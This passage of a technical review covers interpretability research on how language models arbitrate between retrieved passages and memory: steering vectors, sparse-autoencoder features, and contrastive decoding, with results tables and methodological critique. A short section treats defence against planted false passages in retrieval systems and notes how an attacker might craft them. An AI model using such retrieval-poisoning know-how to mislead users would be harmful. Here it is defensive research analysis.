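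However, part of the direction may just represent the presence of a passage, because only one of the two sets of prompts had one. Lou and colleagues tested this by calculating two more directions, one with the false passage replaced by a passage that supported the correct answer, and the other with it replaced by an irrelevant passage. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama answered from memory without steering, and how many percentage points steering toward memory with each direction added. ParaConflict and CounterFact, like MacNoise, use false statements that contradict facts stored in the model.

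| Test | No steering | Gain, direction from false passages | Gain, direction from supporting passages | Gain, direction from irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |

The direction from false passages was the most effective every time, which Lou and colleagues take as evidence that the direction represents more than general sensitivity to context. But on ParaConflict, the direction from irrelevant passages produced 82 percent of the same gain, although those passages offered no competing answer. The three directions were also similar, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.90. Much of the direction's effect may come from making the model respond as if there were no passage.

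Steering also changed answers when there was no conflict. On questions that Llama had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering it toward memory lowered accuracy from 100 percent to between 80.8 and 98.0 percent, depending on the test. If the direction affected only the choice between two sources, those answers should have stayed the same.

These findings may not all apply to u, which Minder and colleagues learned at a different layer, using pairs of prompts that both contained the passage. This keeps u from representing only the presence of a passage, so it isolates the choice of source better, but every training label came from an instruction. To find out whether the model also uses u without an instruction, researchers could measure u · h on prompts that don't include one and check whether this predicts which source the model will follow.

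Even if it does, the value may not indicate which source is correct. The passages in Fakepedia are false by design, and the instruction determined the desired answer in every training pair, so nothing in training tied u to whether a passage was reliable. In the experiments, Minder and colleagues chose between 6 and −6 for each answer. They leave to future work a model that sets the value itself, for example to ignore a retrieved passage it has good reason to doubt.

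## Sparse features for following the passage, using memory and declining to answer

Minder and colleagues trained their direction to change a model's answers, so its effect may overstate its role in the model's normal behavior. Sparse autoencoder features largely avoid this problem because the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations, without information about where an answer came from. Three linked studies searched for features that make a model follow the passage, answer from memory or decline to answer. One edited hundreds of features at once, another increased one feature at a time, and the most recent reduced the hundreds to about ten.

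### SpARE

Zhao and colleagues named their method SpARE. They collected runs on questions whose passages contradicted the model's memory, and sorted them by whether the model gave the passage's answer or its own. They encoded the residual stream at the last position of each prompt with an SAE. Like RAGLens, SpARE scores each feature by mutual information, in this case between the feature's value and the source of the answer:

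I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

Here Z is the feature's value, Y is the source of the answer (passage or memory), and the sum runs over every combination of the two. If a feature's values have the same distribution whichever source the model uses, P(z, y) equals P(z) P(y), so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero.

In each layer, SpARE ranks the features by this score and keeps the fewest top features needed to reach a set share of the layer's total score. For Gemma 2 9B, a share of 1 percent left about 400 features across six layers, or one in 2,000. SpARE labels a feature as a passage feature if its average value was higher in runs that used the passage, and labels the rest as memory features. Gemma had about 240 passage features and 160 memory features.

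To steer toward memory, SpARE removes passage features and adds memory features. Write z for a feature's present value, c for its average in runs that used the passage, and m for its average in runs that used memory:

amount to remove from a passage feature = min(z, c)

amount to add to a memory feature = max(m − z, 0)

The method multiplies each amount by the feature's decoder direction d and applies the total to the residual stream:

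h' = h + α (Σ added × d − Σ removed × d)

Suppose SpARE is steering a model toward its memory with α = 1. If a passage feature has a value of 3 and an average of 5, SpARE subtracts only 3, which is enough to bring it to 0. If a memory feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4, SpARE adds 3 to bring it up to the average. It would add nothing if the value were already 6. Zhao and colleagues used α = 2 for Llama 3 8B, which doubles both changes. The passage feature then contributes −3 to the residual stream, a value that the SAE's encoder could never produce. To steer toward the passage, SpARE swaps the roles of the two groups.

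Every part of this edit mattered. When the researchers applied the average values without adjusting for the current ones, the scores were close to those without steering. Adding features without removing any gave worse scores than no steering. Removing features without adding any reduced both the passage score and the memory score to zero.

The table compares SpARE with some other methods on NQ-Swap. SEA is another method that edits activations. Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, then exaggerates or reverses the difference. The worked examples in the prompt show the model which source to use. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the desired source.

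| Method | Llama 3 8B, toward passage | Llama 3 8B, toward memory | Gemma 2 9B, toward passage | Gemma 2 9B, toward memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 26.6 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Difference of means | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 27.7 |
| SEA, nonlinear version | 57.1 | 13.6 | 61.5 | 23.8 |
| Contrastive decoding | 65.7 | 33.7 | 63.1 | 41.2 |
| Worked examples | 73.4 | 43.7 | 70.2 | 43.1 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 | 44.1 |

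SpARE had the highest average in all 12 comparisons across three models, two test sets and two directions. Some of its leads, including the one-point lead when steering Gemma toward memory, were smaller than the variation between sets of worked examples. Its advantage over the difference of means was much larger, which supports the idea that a sparse dictionary helps separate the choice of source from everything else in the activation.

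Steering with SpARE also reproduced a pattern from unsteered runs that the researchers had not selected for. When Llama 3 8B answers from the passage without steering, its residual stream becomes more uneven from about layer 19, with a few entries much larger than the rest. Steering toward the passage at layer 15 made the residual stream more uneven in later layers, and steering toward memory made it less so. But because SpARE edits hundreds of features at once, these results can't show which features cause the change in behavior or what any one of them represents.

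### One feature at a time

In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested features individually in Llama-3.1-8B and also studied a third behaviour, declining to answer. They gave the model questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, with either the right passage or a retrieved one that lacked the answer. They instructed the model to output "Unknown" if the passage had no relevant information.

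They counted an answer as coming from memory if it was the same with and without the passage and did not appear in the passage. An answer came from the passage if it appeared there and differed from what the model had said without it. To find features linked to a behaviour, they took 500 runs of each kind and calculated a separation score:

s = (share of target runs in which the feature is active) − (share of comparison runs in which it is active)

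Ferrando and colleagues used the same kind of difference to find features for known and unknown entities. The score does not depend on how strongly a feature is active. In each of the two comparisons, following the passage versus using memory and declining versus answering, only about one feature in a thousand scored above 0.2 or below −0.2. When the researchers repeated the selection on new samples of 500, the selected features usually overlapped by more than 60 percent, so the selection depended partly on the sample.

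In each layer, they tested the features that scored above 0.3 in absolute value, with a minimum of three per layer. They raised one feature at a time, with a coefficient between 1 and 80 chosen for each feature using separate questions. The table shows their four goals with examples from the paper. Two rows use the question "Saint Helena was an important port of which company?" and two use a question about which kind of movement an electron lacks in its ground state.

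| Goal | Before steering | After steering | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory to the passage | East India Company | Royal Mail Ship | Enough of the answer's words are in the passage |
| From declining to answering | Unknown | Helical trajectory | Enough of the answer's words are in the passage |
| From the passage to memory | British government | East India Company | The answer is correct |
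| From answering to declining | Angular momentum | Unknown | The model outputs "Unknown" |

Many features, especially those in the early and middle layers, achieved the first two goals on nearly 100 percent of 300 test questions. The best features for restoring an answer from memory succeeded much less often, even though the test included only questions that the model could answer correctly without a passage. Some features made the model decline to answer more than 90 percent of the time. Randomly chosen features did worse on all four goals, whether judged by their average or by the best among them.

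These rates measure how often steering produced the intended behavior, not whether it improved the response. In three of the four illustrations, steering made the response worse. It replaced a correct answer with the name of a ship, a proper abstention with a wrong answer, and another correct answer with "Unknown". The test for the first two goals is also lenient, because a phrase copied from the passage can pass without answering the question.

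Features found in the base model worked about equally well in the version trained to follow instructions. Xin and colleagues also took the features that had switched the model between answering and declining more than 90 percent of the time, and tested them with one to five documents. Their average success rate stayed at about 80 percent or higher. The researchers did not repeat this test for the choice between passage and memory.

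### From "Unknown" to "NULL"

A model that declines always outputs the same word, "Unknown", whereas its answers from a passage vary with the question. A feature that only raised the probability of "Unknown" would therefore get a perfect score for making the model decline. To check for this, Xin and colleagues changed one word of the instruction so that the model had to output "NULL" instead when the passage had no relevant information. They tested 11 features that had produced "Unknown" more than 90 percent of the time, using 300 questions that the model answered from the passage under both instructions.

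The five features from layers 12 to 19 carried over to the new instruction better than the six from layers 22 to 31, whose success rate fell to about 0 percent. In one example of what the later features did instead, the passage was about infrared remote controls and the question was "What does IRC stand for?" Without steering, the model answered "Infrared Remote Control".

| Layer of the feature | Output after steering |
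|---|---|
| 15 | NULL |
| 22 | Infrared often overlooked often overlooked … |
| 29 | Unknown |
| 30 | (nothing) |
| 30, another feature | Unknown yet |
| 31 | Unknown unknown unknown unknown … |
| 31, another feature | None of above |

Three of the six later features made the model write "Unknown" although the word no longer appeared in the prompt, which is strong evidence that they promote the word. Of the other three, one produced repetitive nonsense, one produced nothing, and one produced "None of above", which is arguably a way of declining. The rate of about 0 percent therefore means that the later features did not make the model follow the new instruction, but they may not all encode the word "Unknown".

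Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, help explain the split between layers. They applied the final matrix of Gemma 2 directly to each feature's decoder direction to list the tokens the feature promotes most. They then raised the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the best-ranked token on that list became. This output score was near zero in the first half of the network and rose sharply in the last third. One feature in layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model promoted forms of the word "hair", and moderate steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

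Selecting features with high output scores made steering toward a topic two to three times as effective. The same rule could pick the wrong feature for making a model decline, because it would favour a late-layer feature that makes the model write "Unknown" over a middle-layer feature that makes it use whatever word the prompt specifies.

The layer-15 feature is not specific to the word "Unknown", since it also produced "NULL". It may still represent something narrower than a decision that the evidence is insufficient. Both prompts gave the model a fallback word in the same place in the instruction, and the feature might only make the model copy whatever word is there. Removing the fallback word would test this. If the model then declined in its own words, the feature would have a more general role than copying.

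### What happens to the retrieval heads

The attention patterns fit the idea that these features control where the model copies from. Xin and colleagues identified four retrieval heads, in layers 16, 20, 24 and 26, and measured how much each attended to the passage and to the word "Unknown" in the instruction. Without steering, the heads attended mostly to the passage when the model answered from it. When the model declined or answered from memory, they attended much less to the passage and more to "Unknown".

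As expected, steering with features that made the model use the passage increased attention to the passage and reduced attention to "Unknown". Steering with features that made the model decline had the opposite effect. Four random features caused no significant change.

That last comparison is weaker than it seems because the random features came from layers 17 to 21, and a change in those layers cannot affect a head in layer 16. The features that increased use of the passage came from layers 1 to 15, early enough to affect all four heads. A fair control would have used random features from the same layers.

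Xin and colleagues call the shift in attention direct evidence of the features' causal role. It is good evidence that the features affect the heads, but it doesn't show that the heads then change the answer. Researchers could test this by steering the model while holding the four heads' attention at its unsteered values. If the answer still changed, the features would be acting mainly through other components.

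### Key Path Identification

Most of the hundreds of features that SpARE edits may be unnecessary if one feature can redirect a model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma 2 9B with SpARE's passage features one at a time, in layers 30 and 31. Most had little effect, but a few each corrected more answers than editing all the features in the same layer together. The strongest feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low by mutual information, so a method that selects features by that ranking has to include many weak ones to reach it.

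A feature can predict the source of an answer without influencing which source the model uses. Suppose one feature makes the model copy from the passage and also activates five others that have no effect on the answer. All six will be active in the same runs, and mutual information will rank them about equally. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how the features affect one another, using a method they call Key Path Identification (KPI).

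They began with the ten highest-ranked passage features in each of 19 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They raised each feature separately on ten example questions and recorded the five features whose values rose most in its own layer and in each later one. When one of those five was also on the original list, they drew an arrow to it from the raised feature, producing a graph of causes and effects.

KPI ranks features by the number of arrows that point to them. For example, raising feature A in layer 24 or feature B in layer 25 might strongly raise feature C in layer 28, while nothing raises feature D. C then has two incoming arrows and D has none, so C ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues reason that many passage features may work by activating C. The count favours later layers because they have more features before them, so the method adds a direct test. It steers with the top-ranked features one at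 a time on 200 questions and finds the layer that contains the most effective one. It then keeps the top-ranked features in that layer and earlier layers, and raises them together. Building the graph for Gemma took about four hours on one graphics processor.

The table compares the two methods, with SpARE as Zhang and colleagues ran it. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answers that steering changed to the passage's answer, on questions the model had answered from memory despite a conflicting passage. The last two give the percentage the model still answered correctly under steering, on questions without a conflict that it had already answered from the passage. Without steering, that percentage was 99 to 100.

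| Model and test | Changed to passage, SpARE | Changed to passage, KPI | Still correct, SpARE | Still correct, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQ-Swap | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MacNoise | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MacNoise | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
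| Gemma 2 9B, MacNoise | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

For Gemma, KPI used eleven features on NQ-Swap and eight on MacNoise. The paper's headline result is an average accuracy improvement of 18 percent relative to SpARE. Average accuracy over the six rows rises from 56.7 percent with SpARE to 66.8 percent with KPI, a gain of about 10 percentage points. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise. Without that row, the average gain is 5.6 points.

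Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score in that row to a poor choice of layers, and the published feature lists suggest that layers matter elsewhere too. KPI used eleven features on NQ-Swap with Gemma. Six are in layers that SpARE edits, and all six are on the list that Zhao and colleagues published. The other five are in layers 26 and 28, which SpARE doesn't edit. KPI therefore dropped most of SpARE's features and added some from new layers, so the comparison doesn't show the separate effect of each change.

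Unlike SpARE, KPI only adds features. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding without removing was worse than doing nothing. The two results may be compatible, because KPI pushes a few features close to or beyond their highest recorded values, while SpARE raises hundreds of features in proportion to their averages. The best evidence for redundancy is still the single-feature test in layers 30 and 31, where some features did better alone than with the rest of the list.

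KPI's effects on attention partly resemble those that Xin and colleagues found. Raising the main feature in layer 28 made most heads in the layer that the researchers examined attend more to the answer's tokens in the passage. A strong feature in layer 24 had a similar effect in the examined layer, but it more often reduced this attention in layer 25. The layer 24 feature seems to work by activating later features. A feature with a high mutual information score but little effect on answers raised this attention less consistently.

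### Side effects

As with the direction that Lou and colleagues found, steering changed answers even when there was no conflict. On NQ-Swap, Gemma lost nearly a quarter of its previously correct answers with SpARE and less than one percent with KPI. Editing hundreds of features evidently affected more than which source the model used.

The gap between SpARE and KPI was wider on unfamiliar passages. Zhang and colleagues applied the settings they had chosen on NQ-Swap to FaithEval, whose passages are more complex than simple swaps. Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 48.0 percent of the time without steering, 13.1 percent with SpARE and 60.9 percent with KPI. For Gemma, the figures were 52.0, 50.6 and 60.5 percent. SpARE had raised the Llama model's use of the passage on simple name swaps, so its failure on FaithEval suggests that many of its features were specific to the name-swap prompts.

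KPI had side effects. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the NQ-Swap features lowered Gemma's score only from 62.6 to 61.6 percent, but they lowered Llama 3 8B's from 38.2 to 33.0 percent, nearly as much as SpARE did. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, neither method changed the scores much when the researchers edited only the last position of the prompt. When they edited every position, scores with SpARE dropped to between 23 and 30 percent, close to guessing among four options, and the models began to output fragments of web addresses. Scores with KPI stayed between 60 and 67 percent. SpARE was designed to edit the last position, so editing every position is a stress test of the features and not a measure of the method's normal performance.

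### Telling a mode switch from a promoted word

The "NULL" test suggests that, in general, a feature that selects a behaviour should still have its effect when different words express that behaviour. Features for following the passage already largely meet this standard, because the passage's answer changes from one question to the next.

Refusals need a separate check because they can depend largely on how the reply begins. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke a refusal direction into SAE features for apologies, polite phrasing and official language. Only one of these features produced the opening token that carried the direction's causal effect, and the tokens it promoted were mostly forms of "as".

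By contrast, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that makes a model abstain in words that change with the question. When the researchers added it and asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the model replied that there was no record of any famous historical figure having done so. This is false, since Cleopatra did, but promoting a word could not have produced a denial that fitted the question so closely. When they applied a direction for safety refusals to the same question, the model replied only, "I can't provide information on that."

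A change in wording is not enough to show that steering changed a model's behaviour, because strong steering can break the model in ways that look similar, as the repetition of "often overlooked" shows. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) recommend testing a feature over a range of coefficients and comparing it with random directions that distort the activation equally. They also measured the variety of words in the output, because text with only a third of the normal variety had passed standard checks for loops and length.

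Their results show that testing one feature at a time can miss features that matter in combination. In a small Qwen model, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and car repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together reduced some of these texts to placeholders. KPI could discard such features, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may contain backup circuits that their method does not find.

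Labelling a feature by the text that activates it provides weaker evidence of its role than intervening on it. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) used SpARE's method to select features in cases where a model's memory conflicted with a software tool's output. About half of the labelled features responded to particular tokens or to the prompt's template. Of the 80 highest-ranked features in the most effective set, only five concerned specific people or facts. The features linked to following the tool mostly involved quotation, online search and document structure. The clearest group linked to relying on memory involved words such as "incorrect", "evidence" and "therefore". The researchers interpret this as a contrast between copying and dissenting, with almost no features encoding the remembered answer itself, but the results come from a small trial on an earlier version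 of their test.

None of the three main studies fully shows that the model depends on a particular feature when it runs without steering. To show this, researchers would also have to suppress the feature in runs where the unsteered model declines to answer, and check that the model then answers. The layer-15 feature would be a good candidate for this test.

Even a feature that passed all these tests might cover only some reasons for declining. *Dr. No* (2026) steered abstention features in models that answer questions about images. The method worked best when the question did not fit the image or the answer options did not fit the question. When the right answer was missing from the options, rejecting answers with high uncertainty was still competitive with steering. A retrieved passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer seems closer to this missing-option case. Xin and colleagues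 did not test separately whether their features respond to such passages.

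## Inducing copying compared with restoring recall

Minder and colleagues used one control to switch models between answering from the passage and answering from memory, and for Llama the two settings were equally far from zero. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found much less symmetry in three small models. A small push at any of several places in the prompt made a model copy from the passage. Restoring the remembered answer took a coefficient ten times as large, and the push had to act on the tokens of the false answer. They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, though their evidence is better for the difference in where the push must act than for the difference in how strong it must be.

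### The arbitration vector

In their 2024 study of Atlas, Farahani and Johansson concluded that the model evaluates a passage's relevance before it copies an answer. The new experiment uses relevance to separate copying from recall. Its dataset has 7,642 items covering 27 relations, such as the capital of a country, a person's employer or the instrument a musician plays. Each item has a subject, a true answer and a false one. An OpenAI model wrote sentences of 12 to 16 words that contain the false answer but not the true one.

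Some of the sentences are irrelevant. They mention the false answer while describing something unrelated, such as cooking or the weather, so a model should answer from memory. The others state the false answer as the answer to the question, so a model should copy it. For the capital of Sweden, with Milan as the false answer, two invented examples would be:

- Irrelevant: Shoppers in Milan bought umbrellas this week because the weather had turned unexpectedly cold.
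- Relevant: The capital of Sweden is Milan, according to the records kept by local officials.

To get their steering vector, which they call the arbitration vector, the researchers took a difference of means:

v = (mean with irrelevant sentences) − (mean with relevant sentences)

They add v at chosen layers and tokens. A positive α pushes the model toward memory and a negative α pushes it toward copying.

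Both kinds of sentence contain the false answer and match in style and length, so these properties mostly cancel in the subtraction. But only the relevant sentences name the subject, so part of v may represent whether the passage is about Sweden rather than whether the model copies from it. Some of the relevant sentences are also faulty. For example, the template for where an organisation was formed includes only the year it was formed, 1883, and the departure of the first train to the false answer that year, not the place where it was formed.

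### Three positions in the prompt

Farahani and colleagues tested the vector on Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B. T5Gemma has a separate encoder and decoder, like Atlas, while the other two are decoder-only models like Llama. The test questions came from PopQA and PEQ, two collections of short factual questions about people, places and works. The researchers put a made-up sentence before or after each question. They prompted the model to copy a short span from the sentence if it contained an answer, and otherwise to use its own knowledge.

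They added the vector at one of three positions: the tokens of the false answer, the tokens of the subject, or the last token of the prompt. At each position they varied the layer and the coefficient. They recorded the answers and the perplexity of the text, a rough measure of lost fluency that rises when a language model assigns the words low probability.

The table compares the two interventions. It gives the positions and losses in fluency that the researchers describe for Gemma2-2B, and the best accuracy results on PopQA.

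| | Restoring recall | Inducing copying |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | +30 | −3 |
| Positions that worked | False answer only, in early layers | False answer, subject or last token |
| Effect on perplexity | Sharp spikes | Slight increase |
| Peak accuracy, Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| Peak accuracy, T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| Peak accuracy, OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

At α = ±100, fluency collapsed. If v keeps the length of the original difference, even α = 30 shifts the activations by thirty times the average gap between the two kinds of prompt, far outside the range that either kind produces.

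When Farahani and colleagues pushed Gemma2-2B toward recall at the subject or the last token, it copied significantly less but did not give the true answer instead. Stopping a model from copying is therefore not enough to make it recall the answer. They suggest that the last token is too late to intervene because the model is already relying on the passage by then.

It is less clear whether the other two models, T5Gemma and OLMo-2, share this restriction. The paper's captions describe steering toward recall as successful from every position in both models, but the same wording appears under the figures for induced copying. Some of these captions may be mistakes, or success may mean any drop in copying.

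### From the edited token to the answer

To explain the difference between positions, the researchers tracked across the layers how much attention went to the subject and to the false answer, how much each MLP contributed to the true and false answers, and how probable each answer was. They used more questions for this than for the search for good settings, including 1,776 from PopQA for T5Gemma and 655 for OLMo-2.

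When they steered Gemma2-2B toward recall at the false answer, the sequence was as follows:

1. Attention to the false answer changed abruptly at the layer where they added the vector, then fell in later layers.
2. Attention to the subject rose.
3. The MLPs contributed slightly more to the true answer, with the clearest rise at the last layer.
4. The true answer overtook the false one in probability.

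In the Swedish example, the model would attend less to "Milan" and more to "Sweden", and then produce "Stockholm". This fits Meng and colleagues' account of recall. It would also explain why the intervention has to come early. Once attention has copied "Milan" to the last position, an intervention there must both cancel that word and supply "Stockholm".

With a negative coefficient, attention to the false answer in the passage rose instead, the MLPs then supported that answer, and it became more probable than the remembered one. This happened from all three positions. The researchers describe it as reactivating a process that is already available.

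The steering is causal evidence that changing these tokens changes the answer. The steps in between were only observed, and Farahani and colleagues call the rise in the MLPs' contribution slight and statistically weak. As with the retrieval heads that Xin and colleagues studied, researchers would have to hold attention fixed while steering to test whether attention causes the later changes.

Restored recall may also have a simpler explanation. Farahani and colleagues describe the vector as a jamming signal that hides the false answer from the model. A large enough push in almost any direction might do this by making the token unrecognisable to later layers. The model would then answer from memory for the same reason it would if the word "Milan" were blacked out. Jin and colleagues got a similar effect in GPT-2 XL without a steering vector, by blocking attention to the false answer. Adding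 random vectors of the same length to the same tokens would separate the two explanations. If those restored recall equally well, the direction of v would not matter, and the experiment would show that recall returns when the competing word disappears.

### What "easier" means

The coefficients of +30 and −3 suggest that restoring recall needs ten times as much force, but they apply at different layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, explains that raw coefficients are not comparable across layers or models, because the size of the residual stream changes with depth. Raj instead measures the push as a fraction of the typical activation at that layer:

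relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of the activation)

Suppose v has length 1 at an early layer, where activations have a typical length of 50. A coefficient of 30 then gives a relative strength of 30 × 1 / 50 = 0.6. If v has length 20 at a middle layer, where activations have a typical length of 100, a coefficient of −3 gives 3 × 20 / 100 = 0.6. The two pushes are equally strong, although the first coefficient is ten times the second in magnitude.

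Typical activation lengths can differ greatly between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the same coefficient can therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. This problem is common because most papers report coefficients in raw units, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

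The strength needed also depends on how strongly the model initially favours an answer. Suppose each unit of α changes the gap between two logits by one. If the instruction to copy gives "Milan" a lead of six, restoring "Stockholm" requires a coefficient above 6. If "Stockholm" leads by only one after an irrelevant sentence, a coefficient just below −1 induces copying. This difference would come from the prompts, and a prompt telling the model to rely on its memory might reverse it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction may have affected the boundary they measured, and propose testing the vector with other prompts.

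Other work suggests that such a test matters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared prompts that presented a text as an agent's saved notes with prompts that supplied it directly. A direction learned from the saved-notes prompts lowered the model's preference for the text's answer by 2.30, measured as a difference in log probability. On the prompts that supplied the text directly, it raised that preference by 1.02, the opposite of the intended effect.

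Restoring recall had a higher success rate than inducing copying in all three models. This does not show that recall is easier to produce, because the two tests began with different passages and counted different answers as correct. Restoring recall can succeed only if the model knows the fact. The answer to be copied is always in the prompt, yet inducing copying succeeded only 34 percent of the time in Gemma2-2B. The researchers also describe the aim of inducing copying as making the model copy any token from the context, so a success could be a name from a sentence unrelated to the question, which a user of a retrieval system would not want.

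Farahani and colleagues used only 50 questions from each collection so that they could search many combinations of layer, coefficient and position. With so few questions, a score of 66 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. Chance could easily explain the 10-point gap for OLMo-2, but it is less likely to explain the wider gaps for Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to inflate the peak score.

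Lou and colleagues did not find the same asymmetry in four larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered at the last token of the prompt, the same position at which Farahani and colleagues could not restore recall in Gemma2-2B. Across NQ-Swap and MacNoise, steering toward memory produced larger gains than steering toward the passage in six of eight comparisons. In Gemma 2 9B on MacNoise, steering toward memory raised the rate of answers from memory by 31.4 points, while steering toward the passage raised the rate of answers from the passage by 15.2 points.

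On four other test sets, Lou and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients of 1.6 to 3.0 toward memory and −1.0 to −2.0 toward the passage. Both directions used the same vector at the same layer, so the coefficients are comparable. On each set, the coefficient for memory was 1.1 to 3 times as large in magnitude. Steering at the last token is therefore not too late in every model. Model size may not be the reason for the difference, because Lou and colleagues also used a different kind of vector, longer passages on some tests and no instruction to copy a span.

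The evidence supports only a narrower conclusion, that in Gemma2-2B, with one instruction and short synthetic sentences, the position of the intervention mattered much more for restoring recall than for inducing copying. To establish that restoring recall takes a stronger push than inducing copying, researchers would have to steer in both directions at the same layer and position, start from equally confident answers, and compare the smallest relative push that switches half of the answers.

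### Defending against a false passage

Restoring recall is the direction that matters for defence, because the model in a system under attack should ignore the planted answer. The method that worked in Gemma2-2B is hard to use for this because someone must first find the tokens of the false answer. In the experiment, the researchers knew which word they had planted. An operator who knew this could delete the word or the whole passage instead of steering the model.

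Adding the vector to every name in every passage would avoid the search, but it would also keep the model from using correct answers in the passages. Steering at the last token requires no search either. In Gemma2-2B, it reduced copying but did not restore correct answers.

The test sentences may also be easier to resist than a planted passage. For the "Forcing Recall" evaluation, Farahani and colleagues list generic sentences that do not answer the question, such as one saying that the false answer "was documented in the official records". They also refer in their conclusion to recalling information from "a vague context". If the peak recall scores come from these sentences, they measure whether steering can stop a model from copying a name unconnected to the question. An attacker would write a passage that answers the question directly, and might plant several that agree. The researchers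 did not model a retriever or test realistic passages.

Low perplexity also does not guarantee that a steered model still works normally. Raj tuned steering for seven other behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and limited the loss on three standard tests to one percentage point. On new questions, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings both kept their intended effect and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7 percent did. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities the tests did not cover.

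Defences that work on whole passages do not have to identify which word is false. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a system that trains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower. The system then generates one answer from all the retrieved passages and another with each passage removed in turn, and looks for passages whose removal changes the answer. This should work best against a single planted text, because if five planted texts agree, removing one leaves the other four. The clustering defence by Jiao and colleagues has the opposite weakness. They warn that the pattern it relies on may be too faint when the search returns only a few planted texts.

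## Steering, prompting and contrastive decoding on realistic retrieval tasks

An operator can try to make a model follow or resist a passage without changing the model's activations. One way is to add an instruction to the prompt, which takes almost no effort and works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Another is contrastive decoding, which adjusts the token scores from the last layer. Steering, which does change the activations, is worth the extra trouble only if it works better than both methods on the kind of documents a search returns, without harming the model's other abilities.

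The effect of instructions varies with the prompt and the model. Jin and colleagues found that telling Llama 2 7B to use the passage worked almost as well as pruning attention heads on short prompts about capitals, but had almost no effect on longer documents. Minder and colleagues found that steering worked better than written instructions in an ordinary instruct model, but worse in a model fine-tuned for the task. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) objected that prompting for faithfulness worked only with large models trained to follow instructions, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. That objection is weaker now that much smaller models have the same kind of training.

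### Context-aware decoding

The method that Shi and colleagues proposed instead, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each new token, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. It then combines the two logits for each token:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × (logit with the passage) − α × (logit without it)

Here α sets how much to amplify the passage's effect on the scores. Unlike a steering coefficient, it doesn't change anything inside the network. With α = 0, the model generates text as usual.

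Suppose the passage says that the capital of France is Lyon, and α is 0.5.

| Token | Logit with passage | Logit without passage | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Paris | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.75 |

The passage raised the logit for "Lyon" by 2 and lowered the logit for "Paris" by 1.5, which was not quite enough to change the answer. The formula adds another half of each change, which raises the probability of "Lyon" from 38 to 78 percent. If a passage has no effect on the next token, the logits with and without the passage are equal, and the formula doesn't change them.

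Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the largest model in each of four families, on NQ-Swap and on the original questions with unaltered passages.

| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, context-aware | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
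| OPT 30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

The large gains came from models that were not trained to follow instructions and made poor use of even the true passages. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, gained four points on the false passages and lost three on the true ones. It is an unusual case because its training included Natural Questions, but its results are probably a better guide to current models than LLaMA's.

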